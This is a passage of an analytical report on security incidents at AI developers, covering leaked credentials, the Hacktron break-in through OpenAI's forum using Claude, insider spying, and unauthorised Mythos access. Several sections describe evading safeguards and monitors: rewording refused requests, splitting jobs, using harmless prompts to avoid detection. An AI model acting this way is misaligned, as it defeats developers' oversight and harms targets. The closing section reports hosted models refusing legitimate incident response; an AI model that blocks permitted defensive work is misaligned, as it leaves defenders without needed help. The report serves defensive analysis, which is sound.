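Late in 2025, Wiz looked for the same kind of mistake across the industry. Its *Exposure Report* covers the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI businesses, except the few with no presence on GitHub. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. They searched for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and found verified leaks at 65% of the companies.

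Wiz searched more places than most scanners do, including old versions of code, deleted copies, and the personal projects of people who worked for the companies. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find, so a company can avoid the problem even if it publishes a lot of code.

The 65% figure isn't an estimate for frontier developers, because the list covers only private companies and so leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. It includes Anthropic, but most of the companies on it build products or supply services to other AI firms. Wiz also sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Still, individual cases are worrying. One unnamed company had leaked a token that opened about 1,000 private models, and keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data for many private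 models. The company had exposed these core assets through a peripheral system.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings about these leaks either did not reach the affected company or received no reply, often because the company had no official channel for receiving them.

Earlier that year, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that an exposed key from xAI, the frontier developer of the Grok models, gave access to private models. A researcher quoted in the article saw no indication that the key also gave access to government or user data. Such a key generally lets its holder query a model. This is much less access than a copy of the weights would give, but it may still reveal what the developer has trained the model on.

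### Exposures in the second half of 2026

There seems to be no public case from the second half of 2026 in which a frontier developer left its own storage bucket open to everyone. The closest cases involve Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI.

In July, a researcher found that Grok Build was sending users' entire code repositories to a storage bucket controlled by the tool's developer. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that the repositories could contain access keys and database passwords. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the tool in the wrong folder and saw it upload personal documents and a password manager's database. The company disabled the feature and promised to delete the data. Outsiders could not open the bucket, but the incident shows how much a developer's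 storage can contain. If the bucket had had a setting like the one in Anthropic's CMS, the damage would have been far greater than in Anthropic's case.

In November, the security firm Claroc examined web applications that people had built with Grok and published. Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that 37,571 were still online and that 35,578 of those (94.7%) opened without a login. Their addresses contained random characters, but Claroc could find them in public records of internet addresses. When Claroc tested the publishing screen from its own paid account, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected.

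Most of the applications were games, calculators and ordinary web pages that needed no protection. Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 of them, about 2% of the open ones, held private information. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) refers to a flaw that leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, well beyond that estimate.

Employees of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open applications. According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), these contained confidential onboarding plans for a sales team, a sales map with 594 customer accounts, the addresses of internal systems, and proposals to advertisers and US federal agencies. All 24 went offline after Claroc reported them on 8 and 9 November. SpaceXSI replied that applications stay private until their creators choose to share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts are set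 to "only me" by default. Claroc accepted that users decide whether to publish, but argued that the preselected option can leave their information unprotected. Both can be right, but if the employees' default was private, somebody must have changed it for those 24 applications, so a better default alone wouldn't have prevented the exposure. Nothing in the reports suggests that model weights or training code were accessible.

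A larger exposure in October involved 302.ai, which sells access to other companies' models and is not a frontier developer. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an open storage bucket with 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) adds that the files included business documents. Cybernews, which found the bucket, did not confirm any malicious access. A company that resells a developer's models can expose users' conversations even if the developer's own storage is secure.

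### Whether AI makes these exposures easier to find

The public accounts don't credit AI with finding any of these exposures. Nolan argues that tools such as Claude Code and Codex make such exposures much easier to find, because they can collect public files automatically and spot patterns in file names that a person might miss. This is plausible, but Wiz found DeepSeek's database within minutes using older methods, so AI could not have saved it much time.

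AI probably helps attackers more with reading exposed code than with finding it. The Claude Code source is about 500,000 lines, or 5 million tokens at about ten tokens a line. A model could read all of it once for under $25, based on RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 500 hours.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because criminals and spies don't report the files they find, and the owner might have no record of the download. In Microsoft's case, an administrator would have had to switch on logging for that particular storage account to see who was using the link.

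### Are such leaks harmless?

The best argument that the Anthropic leaks were harmless is that little of the material was secret for long, or secret at all. AISI published test results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, within weeks of the draft leaking. Customers had always had access to the compressed form of Claude Code, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it. In July, xAI voluntarily published the full source code of Grok Build, a competing tool, which suggests that a developer can tolerate outsiders reading such code.

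But the readable version of Claude Code included the original names, comments and structure, which InfoQ considers a different kind of exposure. Comments often explain why a programmer did something, which can be hard to work out from compressed code. Competitors could also see which features Anthropic was preparing. Paz was concerned that the code might reveal non-public details of Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes, which could help a sophisticated attacker look for ways around its safeguards.

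Attackers can also use leaked information to deceive people. Someone who knows the venue of a private retreat and the name of one prominent guest can write a much more convincing email to the organisers. After the Claude Code leak, Trend Micro found attackers using people's interest in the code as bait. The victims of such a scheme need not work for the developer.

Leaked credentials are more dangerous than any of this, because an attacker can use them immediately. Microsoft's and DeepSeek's exposures included credentials, but Anthropic said the Claude Code release did not. Based on the public evidence, the two Anthropic leaks were therefore less serious than those earlier cases, although they may have helped an attacker prepare for a later attempt.

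Neither Anthropic leak is evidence that anyone stole model weights. The first exposed material for a website, and even a detailed description of Mythos would not allow anyone to run it. The second exposed a program that runs on customers' computers and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's side, so the program doesn't need to contain the weights. Nolan reports that the release did not expose them. People later used Mythos without authorisation, but using a model does not require a copy of its weights.

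## Employee accounts and shared logins

Most keys that developers have accidentally exposed give access to one service each, but an employee's login usually gives access to many more, because companies let staff use one account for email, documents, code and internal tools. An attacker who takes over that account can do whatever the employee can.

### How one login opens many services

With single sign-on, employees give their password to only one login service. When an employee opens the company's help forum, for example, the forum sends the browser to the login service, which checks the password and usually requires something more, such as a code from the employee's phone. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the forum accepts as proof of who the employee is. The browser sends the token with every later request, so the employee doesn't have to log in again for each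 page.

A well-designed login token specifies which service it is for, what its holder may do there and when it expires. Other services should reject it. If they don't check, or if the login service issues tokens that are too broad, a token issued for one service will also work on others. Someone who steals a token doesn't need the employee's password or phone, because the employee has already logged in.

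Companies have good reasons to use single sign-on despite the risk. People with one password to remember are less likely to reuse a weak one, and when somebody leaves, the company can close one account instead of thirty. A forum that uses single sign-on never receives the password, so an intruder can't steal it there. How dangerous a stolen login is depends on how many services accept it.

Suppose that 20 services accept one another's tokens, and that each has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the intruder can then enter all 20. If AI tools double the risk to each service, the chance of at least one break-in rises to about 56%. If the service that holds the company's code accepts only its own tokens, an intruder can't enter it with tokens from another service, and its risk is 4% even after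 the doubling.

Least privilege means giving each account or program only the access it needs, which limits the damage if a login is compromised. A program that only reads code shouldn't be able to change it, and an engineer who moves to another team should lose access to the old team's systems. Companies often forget to remove that access, and Brockman lists forgotten permissions among the old gaps that AI makes easier to find and exploit.

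### The Hacktron test

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work for Hacktron, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes as a small firm in India. In 2026 they began looking for security flaws at frontier developers. On 23 July they started to examine OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse, another company's open-source forum software.

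The researchers found a flaw in a component of the forum software. Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) notes that the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum was still running a version without the fix. Trent's *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (2026) adds that nobody had treated the fix as a security matter, which may be why it hadn't been widely adopted.

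The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a program that would use the flaw to take control of the forum's server. According to 第一财经, they had a special version that Anthropic offers to qualified security researchers. Over several sessions, the model produced a program that worked only with one of the standard protections switched off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers gave it the same problem. In about three hours, it wrote a working program for a different type of computer, which it then adapted. By the following morning, the researchers had tested the result on their own copy of the forum software and used it on OpenAI's forum.

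The researchers now controlled a forum server and could access the login tokens of people who had signed in. From there, a separate weakness in OpenAI's login system let them enter the same people's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The account owners didn't have to click on anything, so training staff to spot suspicious emails would not have helped. Some of the owners worked at OpenAI, and one had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. The researchers used that connection to reach the company's large internal code repository. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Hacktron as saying that it took less than 72 hours to get from the first discovery to repository access.

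As proof, the researchers had the employee's Codex account propose a harmless change, which added a line with their team's name to a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept the change. The researchers then stopped and reported what they had found. Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. OpenAI has said it narrowed the permissions of the forum's login tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. It has not publicly described the weakness, but the fix suggests that the tokens gave more access than a forum needs.

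### Dates and details in dispute

Deutscher dates the test to 23 and 24 June, which must be a mistake, because the same article dates the breakthrough to the day Anthropic released Opus 5. 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, gives the release date as 24 July and says that Hacktron filed its report on 25 July. Fortune also covered the release in late July. 第一财经 says the researchers discovered the forum flaw on 25 July, which would leave no time for the failed attempts with the older model. Trent's start date of 23 July fits the other evidence better.

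Reports also differ on how many employees were affected. The Hacker News writes that the researchers took over the accounts of several OpenAI employees, while *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) mentions one. The researchers could probably access several accounts and needed only one to reach the code.

Whether they read any of that code matters more, and accounts differ. 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that they read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. Trent writes that they proved their access without reading source code, and Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, agrees. Both accounts could be true if the files were documentation, like the one they proposed to change. OpenAI's review found that they read a limited amount of information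 about its private repositories, which included some code according to 第一财经's version of the statement.

Nobody has reported that the researchers obtained model weights or changed any of OpenAI's code. They could propose a change, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to approve it. They wrote that the accounts might have given them access to a huge range of material, including Slack messages and emails, since people can connect such services to ChatGPT and Codex. They didn't test this, and they chose not to find out how much further they could go.

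### What the bounty covered

On 1 September, OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 through its bug bounty programme. By OpenAI's account, the money was for the flaw on its own side and not for what the researchers had done to Discourse. The programme therefore covered the login weakness but not the testing of the forum, which was how the researchers got in. Press accounts that call the whole exercise an authorised test slightly overstate what OpenAI had permitted.

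OpenAI had a sensible reason to set that limit, since a company can't normally give outsiders permission to attack software that another company runs. But criminals don't follow the rules of bounty programmes, and a researcher who had followed them strictly might never have learned what a forum login could give access to. A developer could reduce this problem by inviting researchers to attack a copy of the forum connected to test accounts.

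Trent objects to the size of the payment and cites another commentator's suggestion that a buyer who wanted the code might have paid $100 million. That figure is a guess, and Trent doesn't rely on it. Hacktron's costs are better documented: it spent less than $3,000 on AI use across a wider campaign that looked for related flaws at OpenAI and several other large companies. Excluding salaries and earlier research, that is well within the budget of RAND's second-lowest class of attacker.

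Pedhapati said they were just three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions, and doubted that they were as capable as other attackers. This is modest, since all three find security flaws for a living. But other people can get similar tools. 张 cites the security company ThreatDown, which found criminals buying access to comparable AI-assisted accounts on online forums for as little as $800.

### Claude's part and the login system's part

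Trent argues that Claude got too much credit in the headlines. People chose the target, found the weakness in the login system and decided when to stop, while the model wrote one piece of software. On this reading, the break-in happened because nobody had installed a fix and the login system trusted a forum too much, both familiar problems. The opposite reading is that a new model made the break-in possible, because the same researchers had been stuck until Anthropic released it.

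For a single case, this is unusually good evidence that the model mattered. The researchers, the flaw and the target stayed the same, and the result changed within hours of the model changing. But this was only one trial, and the researchers had spent a day on the problem before Opus 5 arrived, so some of the improvement may have come from what they had learned.

Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, reviewed Hacktron's report. He estimates that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find such flaws, and he argues that AI agents are now spreading that skill to less capable people. Hacktron's success supports the idea that AI speeds up experts, but it is weak evidence about less capable people, because none took part. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs is better evidence for that part of Saxe's argument.

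Claude's work also doesn't explain how a forum led to OpenAI's internal code. Hacktron itself described the second step as a problem with OpenAI's login system, unrelated to Discourse. Anyone who controlled another service that relied on the same login arrangement could have done the same thing, and they might have got that control without AI, by using a stolen administrator's password.

A better login system, in which the forum's tokens worked only on the forum, would have kept the attack away from the code. Claude's program would then have given the researchers access to only a forum server and perhaps some private messages. If somebody had installed the year-old fix, the researchers would have needed to find another flaw.Switching to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would probably have delayed the attack. The researchers might have given up, or they might have finished the program themselves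 a few weeks later.

The login weakness therefore accounts for most of the possible damage, and the model for most of the speed. The login weakness matters more for OpenAI, because it can control its own tokens but not the release of Anthropic's next model. Speed still matters, because a company that used to have months to install a fix before anyone exploited the flaw may now have days. The fix in this case had been available for about a year.

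More evidence could change that weighting. OpenAI could search its records for forum tokens used on ChatGPT before July. If it found any, the weakness was already dangerous without Opus 5. An equally skilled team could also attempt the forum step without AI, on a private copy. If the team succeeded in a few days, Claude mattered less than it seems to have.

Hacktron's wider campaign might offer a third comparison, since other companies have different login systems. If the researchers usually got no further than the first server, that would support Trent. But 李 notes that most of the published details and company confirmations concern OpenAI, so outsiders can't make this comparison yet.

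Hacktron says Shopify was the only company it tested that noticed the campaign, even though the researchers sent thousands of faulty files and crashed programs. OpenAI's models assess almost all of its security alerts, but that helps only when something raises an alert. A developer may never see a crash on a forum that another company hosts.

### Why one large repository matters

A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Google and Meta are known for using monorepos, which let an engineer change a shared component and everything that depends on it together. OpenAI's is evidently very large, since Hacktron's proposed change was number 1,186,742 in the single sequence GitHub uses to number proposed changes and reported issues.

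A monorepo helps an intruder for much the same reason. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Plumb interviewed, calls it a "monolithic target". Plumb explains that GitHub lets a company limit a program to certain repositories and give it access that expires after an hour, but these permissions apply to a whole repository, so the company can't let someone read one folder and hide another. A company can require a second person to approve changes to particular folders, which protects the code from tampering but doesn't stop anyone from reading it.

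A repository's size no longer gives it much protection. Erik Avakian, a security adviser and former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can navigate code much faster than a human attacker can, because developers build them to search code and work out how its parts fit together. In the Hacktron test, the employee's Codex account was already connected to the repository. A thief using that account could ask Codex where the training methods were, and the questions might look like routine work.

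Avakian advises starting with the credential an agent uses and establishing what it can read, what it can change and which other systems it can reach. Many agents inherit their user's access. Avakian would give each agent a separate identity, with short-lived credentials and only the permissions it needs for its job. The security firm Zenity Labs found a flaw in another OpenAI product that shows the risk of inherited access. The Hacker News reports that if a customer's employee had clicked one malicious link, the click could have created an agent with that employee's access and its approval checks switched off. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

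The repository does not contain model weights, which is the best reason not to exaggerate the incident. However, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, including code that makes its models faster and more efficient. If those secrets include training code, the repository is a core system even without the weights.

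A developer can move its most sensitive work into separate repositories that few people can open. Avakian recommends this where two pieces of code need different levels of protection. But engineers and their agents can then no longer see the whole system at once, and that view is much of why a monorepo is useful to them. No public account seems to exist of how much sensitive code OpenAI separates in this way, so outsiders can't judge how much Hacktron could have obtained through its access.

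### The May 2026 attack on employee devices

Two months before the Hacktron test, real attackers also reached some of OpenAI's internal code through its employees. They hid malicious code in TanStack, a family of open-source tools that programmers install to build websites. This kind of attack, which spreads through software that other programmers install, is called a software supply-chain attack. The malicious code affected two OpenAI employees' devices and searched for credentials.

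The Hacker News quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw unauthorised access to a limited subset of the code repositories that the two employees could open. The attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories. OpenAI said they took no other information or code, and that the attack did not compromise user data, production systems or intellectual property. The company isolated the affected devices and accounts.

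OpenAI is the only source for how far the attackers got. If its account is right, the incident shows the value of least privilege, because the two employees' access limited what the attackers could reach. The incident also supports Trent's side of the argument about Claude, because the attackers needed employees to install a trusted tool, and a program that searches a computer for passwords and tokens doesn't need a language model.

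Other attackers have targeted AI accounts directly. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that a tool for using Codex through a web page, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' login tokens to an attacker's server for about a month. The tool worked as promised, and a user who inspected its public source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. There is no indication that any of the tokens belonged to OpenAI's staff. If one had, the attacker might have gained much the same access as Hacktron without going through the forum.

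### The recording-device case

An insider doesn't have to steal a login. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has ruled on the charge, and he is presumed innocent.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI estimated that someone had concealed it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Bonifacic's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to work out what the device was.

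Prosecutors allege that security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. They say he went in on 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, and appeared to look behind the television. They also allege that he left a bag in another room that day, and that security staff opened it there and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Officials told ABC News that the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

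Prosecutors also allege in the complaint that before 28 September the engineer repeatedly used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. They cite chatbot prompts about building a recording device too. If these allegations are true, he used software mainly to plan conventional spying. The allegations do not include a claim that an AI tool gave him secret documents.

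Least privilege is hard to apply to questions like these, because employees have to find and book rooms every day. A company could hide executives' calendars from most staff, but could hardly hide its own address. But it can record who asked what, and these records seem to have helped the prosecutors here. They are less reliable when an outsider has taken over an account, because they then identify the employee whose login was used.

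Later court filings state that the engineer, a Saudi national, had been in contact on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family and had expressed interest in moving back to Saudi Arabia after OpenAI went public. Neither fact shows that he was working for a government, and the charge concerns only the interception of conversations. On 24 November, after he had left OpenAI, a federal judge ruled he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. If convicted, he faces up to five years in prison.

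## Contractors and access to restricted models

AI developers also give logins to people they don't employ. Contractors write training data, grade models' answers and test new models before release, and selected customers use models that aren't available to the public. These people can be as careless or dishonest as employees, but the developer knows less about them and often doesn't control the computers they work on.

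### Why a developer might limit who uses a model

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a general release. It gave access to a limited group through Project Glasswing, a programme it presented as a head start for the organisations behind widely used software.

The restriction protects Anthropic too. The company depends on other firms' operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so it becomes safer when those firms fix flaws in these products. It can also use the model to check its own systems before outsiders can use it to attack them. Anthropic also has fewer users to monitor and knows who they are. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring, so staff can review it if they notice unusual activity on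 an account.

A drawback is that access becomes worth stealing. Nobody needs to steal a login for a model that anyone can buy.

### Who gets access

Project Glasswing started with a dozen launch partners (including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later that month, it publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of the newer Mythos 5.

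Anthropic still releases its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable adds safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Security staff who want Mythos apply through a verification program, which has had three tiers since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's stricter approach with OpenAI's attempt to make its tools available to anyone who could prove a defensive purpose. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers.

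| Tier | Who can apply | What differs from the public models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos models, and fewer blocks on tasks such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also permits authorised test attacks and the development of tools for them |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also permits authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; the US government helps to review applicants |
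| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on the newest ones |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |

The two companies' approaches have become much more alike. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos. Now a freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

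Both companies also set rules for how approved users protect their accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations to confirm that they use a second login step and replace their access keys at least every seven days. For the two higher tiers, organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and that staff work on devices the organisation controls. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, such as the key limits, but Anthropic mostly relies on the customer's confirmation for others, such as the background checks.

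### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group combined this person's credentials with information from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

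The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. SiliconANGLE reports that the group stayed away from offensive work to avoid detection, which is less reassuring than a lack of interest in it. The tactic is sensible because a developer that looks only for dangerous requests won't notice someone who asks for a web page. To catch such a user, the developer would have to notice that a contractor's account was active at odd hours, from unfamiliar places, or on work unrelated to evaluating a model.

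Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement does not make clear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, about two weeks after the announcement.

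The evidence that the group used Mythos is fairly good, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but no public evidence seems to support that.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. For example, if each of 2,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a login, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. For a team of 75, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, it is about 7%, although the risk grows as more teams join.

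The group reportedly gained access through a contractor that Anthropic relied on to test its models, not through a partner company, so even perfect vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented it. A stricter login might not have either, because the contractor's worker belonged to the group and could presumably have completed any extra step. Anthropic would have done better to give evaluators access only from machines that it or the contractor controlled, and only while they had a test to run.

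Lindner also concluded that if members of a random forum could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because the forum happened to include someone with a valid login. China may still have gotten in, though, and a state's intelligence service would be much less likely than the forum's members to show a journalist what it had.

No public account attributes the group's access to AI. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack". Anthropic had restricted the model because of what it could do to other people's software, but those abilities had little to do with why the restriction failed.

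### The breaches at Mercor and Mixpanel

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce data for improving AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used, and used it to get into Mercor's systems. Mercor confirmed the breach at the start of April.

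The developers worried that Mercor's files might reveal how they train their models. A developer's instructions to its experts show which skills it is trying to improve and what it counts as a good answer. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the attackers may have taken information about training methods, which a rival could use without any contact with the developer.

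Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had affected its proprietary datasets, and said its users' data was safe. Anthropic also investigated.

In June, Mercor (2026) concluded that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, and the arrangement is a good defence, because a vendor can't lose files it never holds. But Mercor has obvious reasons to reassure its customers, and it shared the findings about each customer only with that customer. The amount of information exposed is also a poor measure of the harm. If Bloomberg's account is right, a small amount of information about Anthropic's practices was enough to help outsiders use its most restricted model.

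OpenAI had dealt with a milder case a few months earlier. In November 2025, it told customers that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people navigated its website for software developers. The attacker exported a dataset that included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some of these customers. OpenAI said its own systems were secure and that the attacker had not obtained chats, passwords, access keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect phishing emails.

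Everyone on this list of names and email addresses had visited a site for people who build software with OpenAI's models, and many of them probably held access keys. An attacker with the list knows that they have accounts, which makes a fake email about an account problem more believable. An AI developer can reduce this risk by sending its analytics supplier random identifiers instead of names, so that a thief gets only a record of anonymous clicks.

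### What a developer can do afterwards

The forum group used Mythos, but nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights. The difference matters most after the developer discovers the problem, because it can cut off access to a model it hosts but can't disable a copy running elsewhere.

Once a developer knows about unauthorised use, it can cancel the credentials, end the open sessions and read its records to learn what the intruder asked. It can also switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withdrawn access from a single customer, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile network and a new Glasswing partner. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House asked for this because of the SK parent group's business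 interests in China, and that Anthropic complied immediately. Both cases involved legitimate users, but they show that a developer can cut off access quickly once it knows whose access to remove.

After a developer cancels a login, the intruder still has whatever they learned from the model, such as a list of software flaws. The developer can warn the software's owners if its records show which flaws the intruder found. An intruder could also use the model's answers for distillation, but that takes a great many of them. At $40 per million output tokens, the current price of Mythos 5.2, three million answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would cost $120,000 a day. A sudden bill of that size on a contractor's account should be easy to spot.

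A developer has far fewer options if someone steals the weights, because it can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computers. It can find and close the route the thief used, alert the authorities, and ask hosting companies to take down public copies. It can also assume that attackers have the model and help defenders fix the vulnerabilities it is likely to find. Project Glasswing gives defenders similar help, but before attackers have such a model.

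### How long a restriction helps

A developer can restrict only its own model. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months held after April 2026, models that anyone could download would have matched Mythos Preview sometime between August and November. The estimate is an average over many tests, so it might be wrong for this model, but few people expect such a lead to last for years.

Some security professionals think the lead was small to begin with. In June, more than 100 of them asked the US government to lift its order against Anthropic's models. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes their letter, which called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many signers said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones,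 for security audits.

The contractors wanted the models back, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Their argument also weakens their case for regaining access. If other models are nearly as good, a restriction does little to stop attackers, but defenders also lose little by it. In the same Associated Press story, a US official confirms that Mythos found flaws in classified government systems. This shows that Mythos is powerful, but a rival model might have found the same flaws.

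A few months' lead helps defenders if they use it. Anthropic says the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws. Mozilla's figure is more informative because it includes only flaws that were fixed.

OpenAI also delayed a model, Astra, in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra is now generally available with standard safeguards. Restricted access is temporary at both companies, so their lasting protection comes from the safeguards on the public versions.

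### What the public safeguards stop

Safeguards have to distinguish defenders' work from attackers' work, and the two look much alike. Both groups search code for flaws, and defenders often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will agree to fix it.

Anthropic, for example, lets the public version of Claude Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards block the model from running test attacks, writing programs that exploit a flaw, and scanning software whose source code the user doesn't have, according to SecurityWeek. These rules favor a program's owners over outsiders, who usually don't have its source code. They protect open-source software much less, because attackers can read that code too. They would also have protected Anthropic less after Claude Code's source leaked.

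Anthropic also says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The model is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at writing programs to exploit them. This limit is harder to get around than a refusal, because a user can't persuade a model to use a skill it lacks. But the limit may not last, because Anthropic attributes the skill Opus 5 does have to general improvement, which continues with each new model.

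OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

The public model therefore refuses nearly all such requests when someone makes them openly, as in OpenAI's published examples. Those examples are weaker evidence of how it handles disguised requests. The attacker in the OALABS logs usually got past a refusal by rewording the request, although those models were older. An attacker can also split a job into small steps that each look harmless, or send the refused steps to a downloadable model.

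Approved users can do things a developer did not expect. Hacktron's researchers, who reportedly had the special version of Opus 4.8, were looking for flaws at Anthropic's largest rival. They reported what they found, so the vetting arguably worked. But Anthropic could only judge who they were, and could not know in advance which company's systems they would reach.

### Defenders who meet refusals

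After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders had to work out what the models had done. The responders first tried hosted models, which run on a developer's computers and are available to customers over the internet. Safeguards on the hosted models blocked their requests, so they used an open-weight model instead.

Models can refuse to help responders analyse a break-in because an attacker might make the same request. Responders have to show the model the attacker's commands and malicious code and ask what they do. In this case, the defenders had the more restricted tools because OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on the models that broke in. Axios found in August that many other defenders also faced high refusal rates from the leading developers' models.

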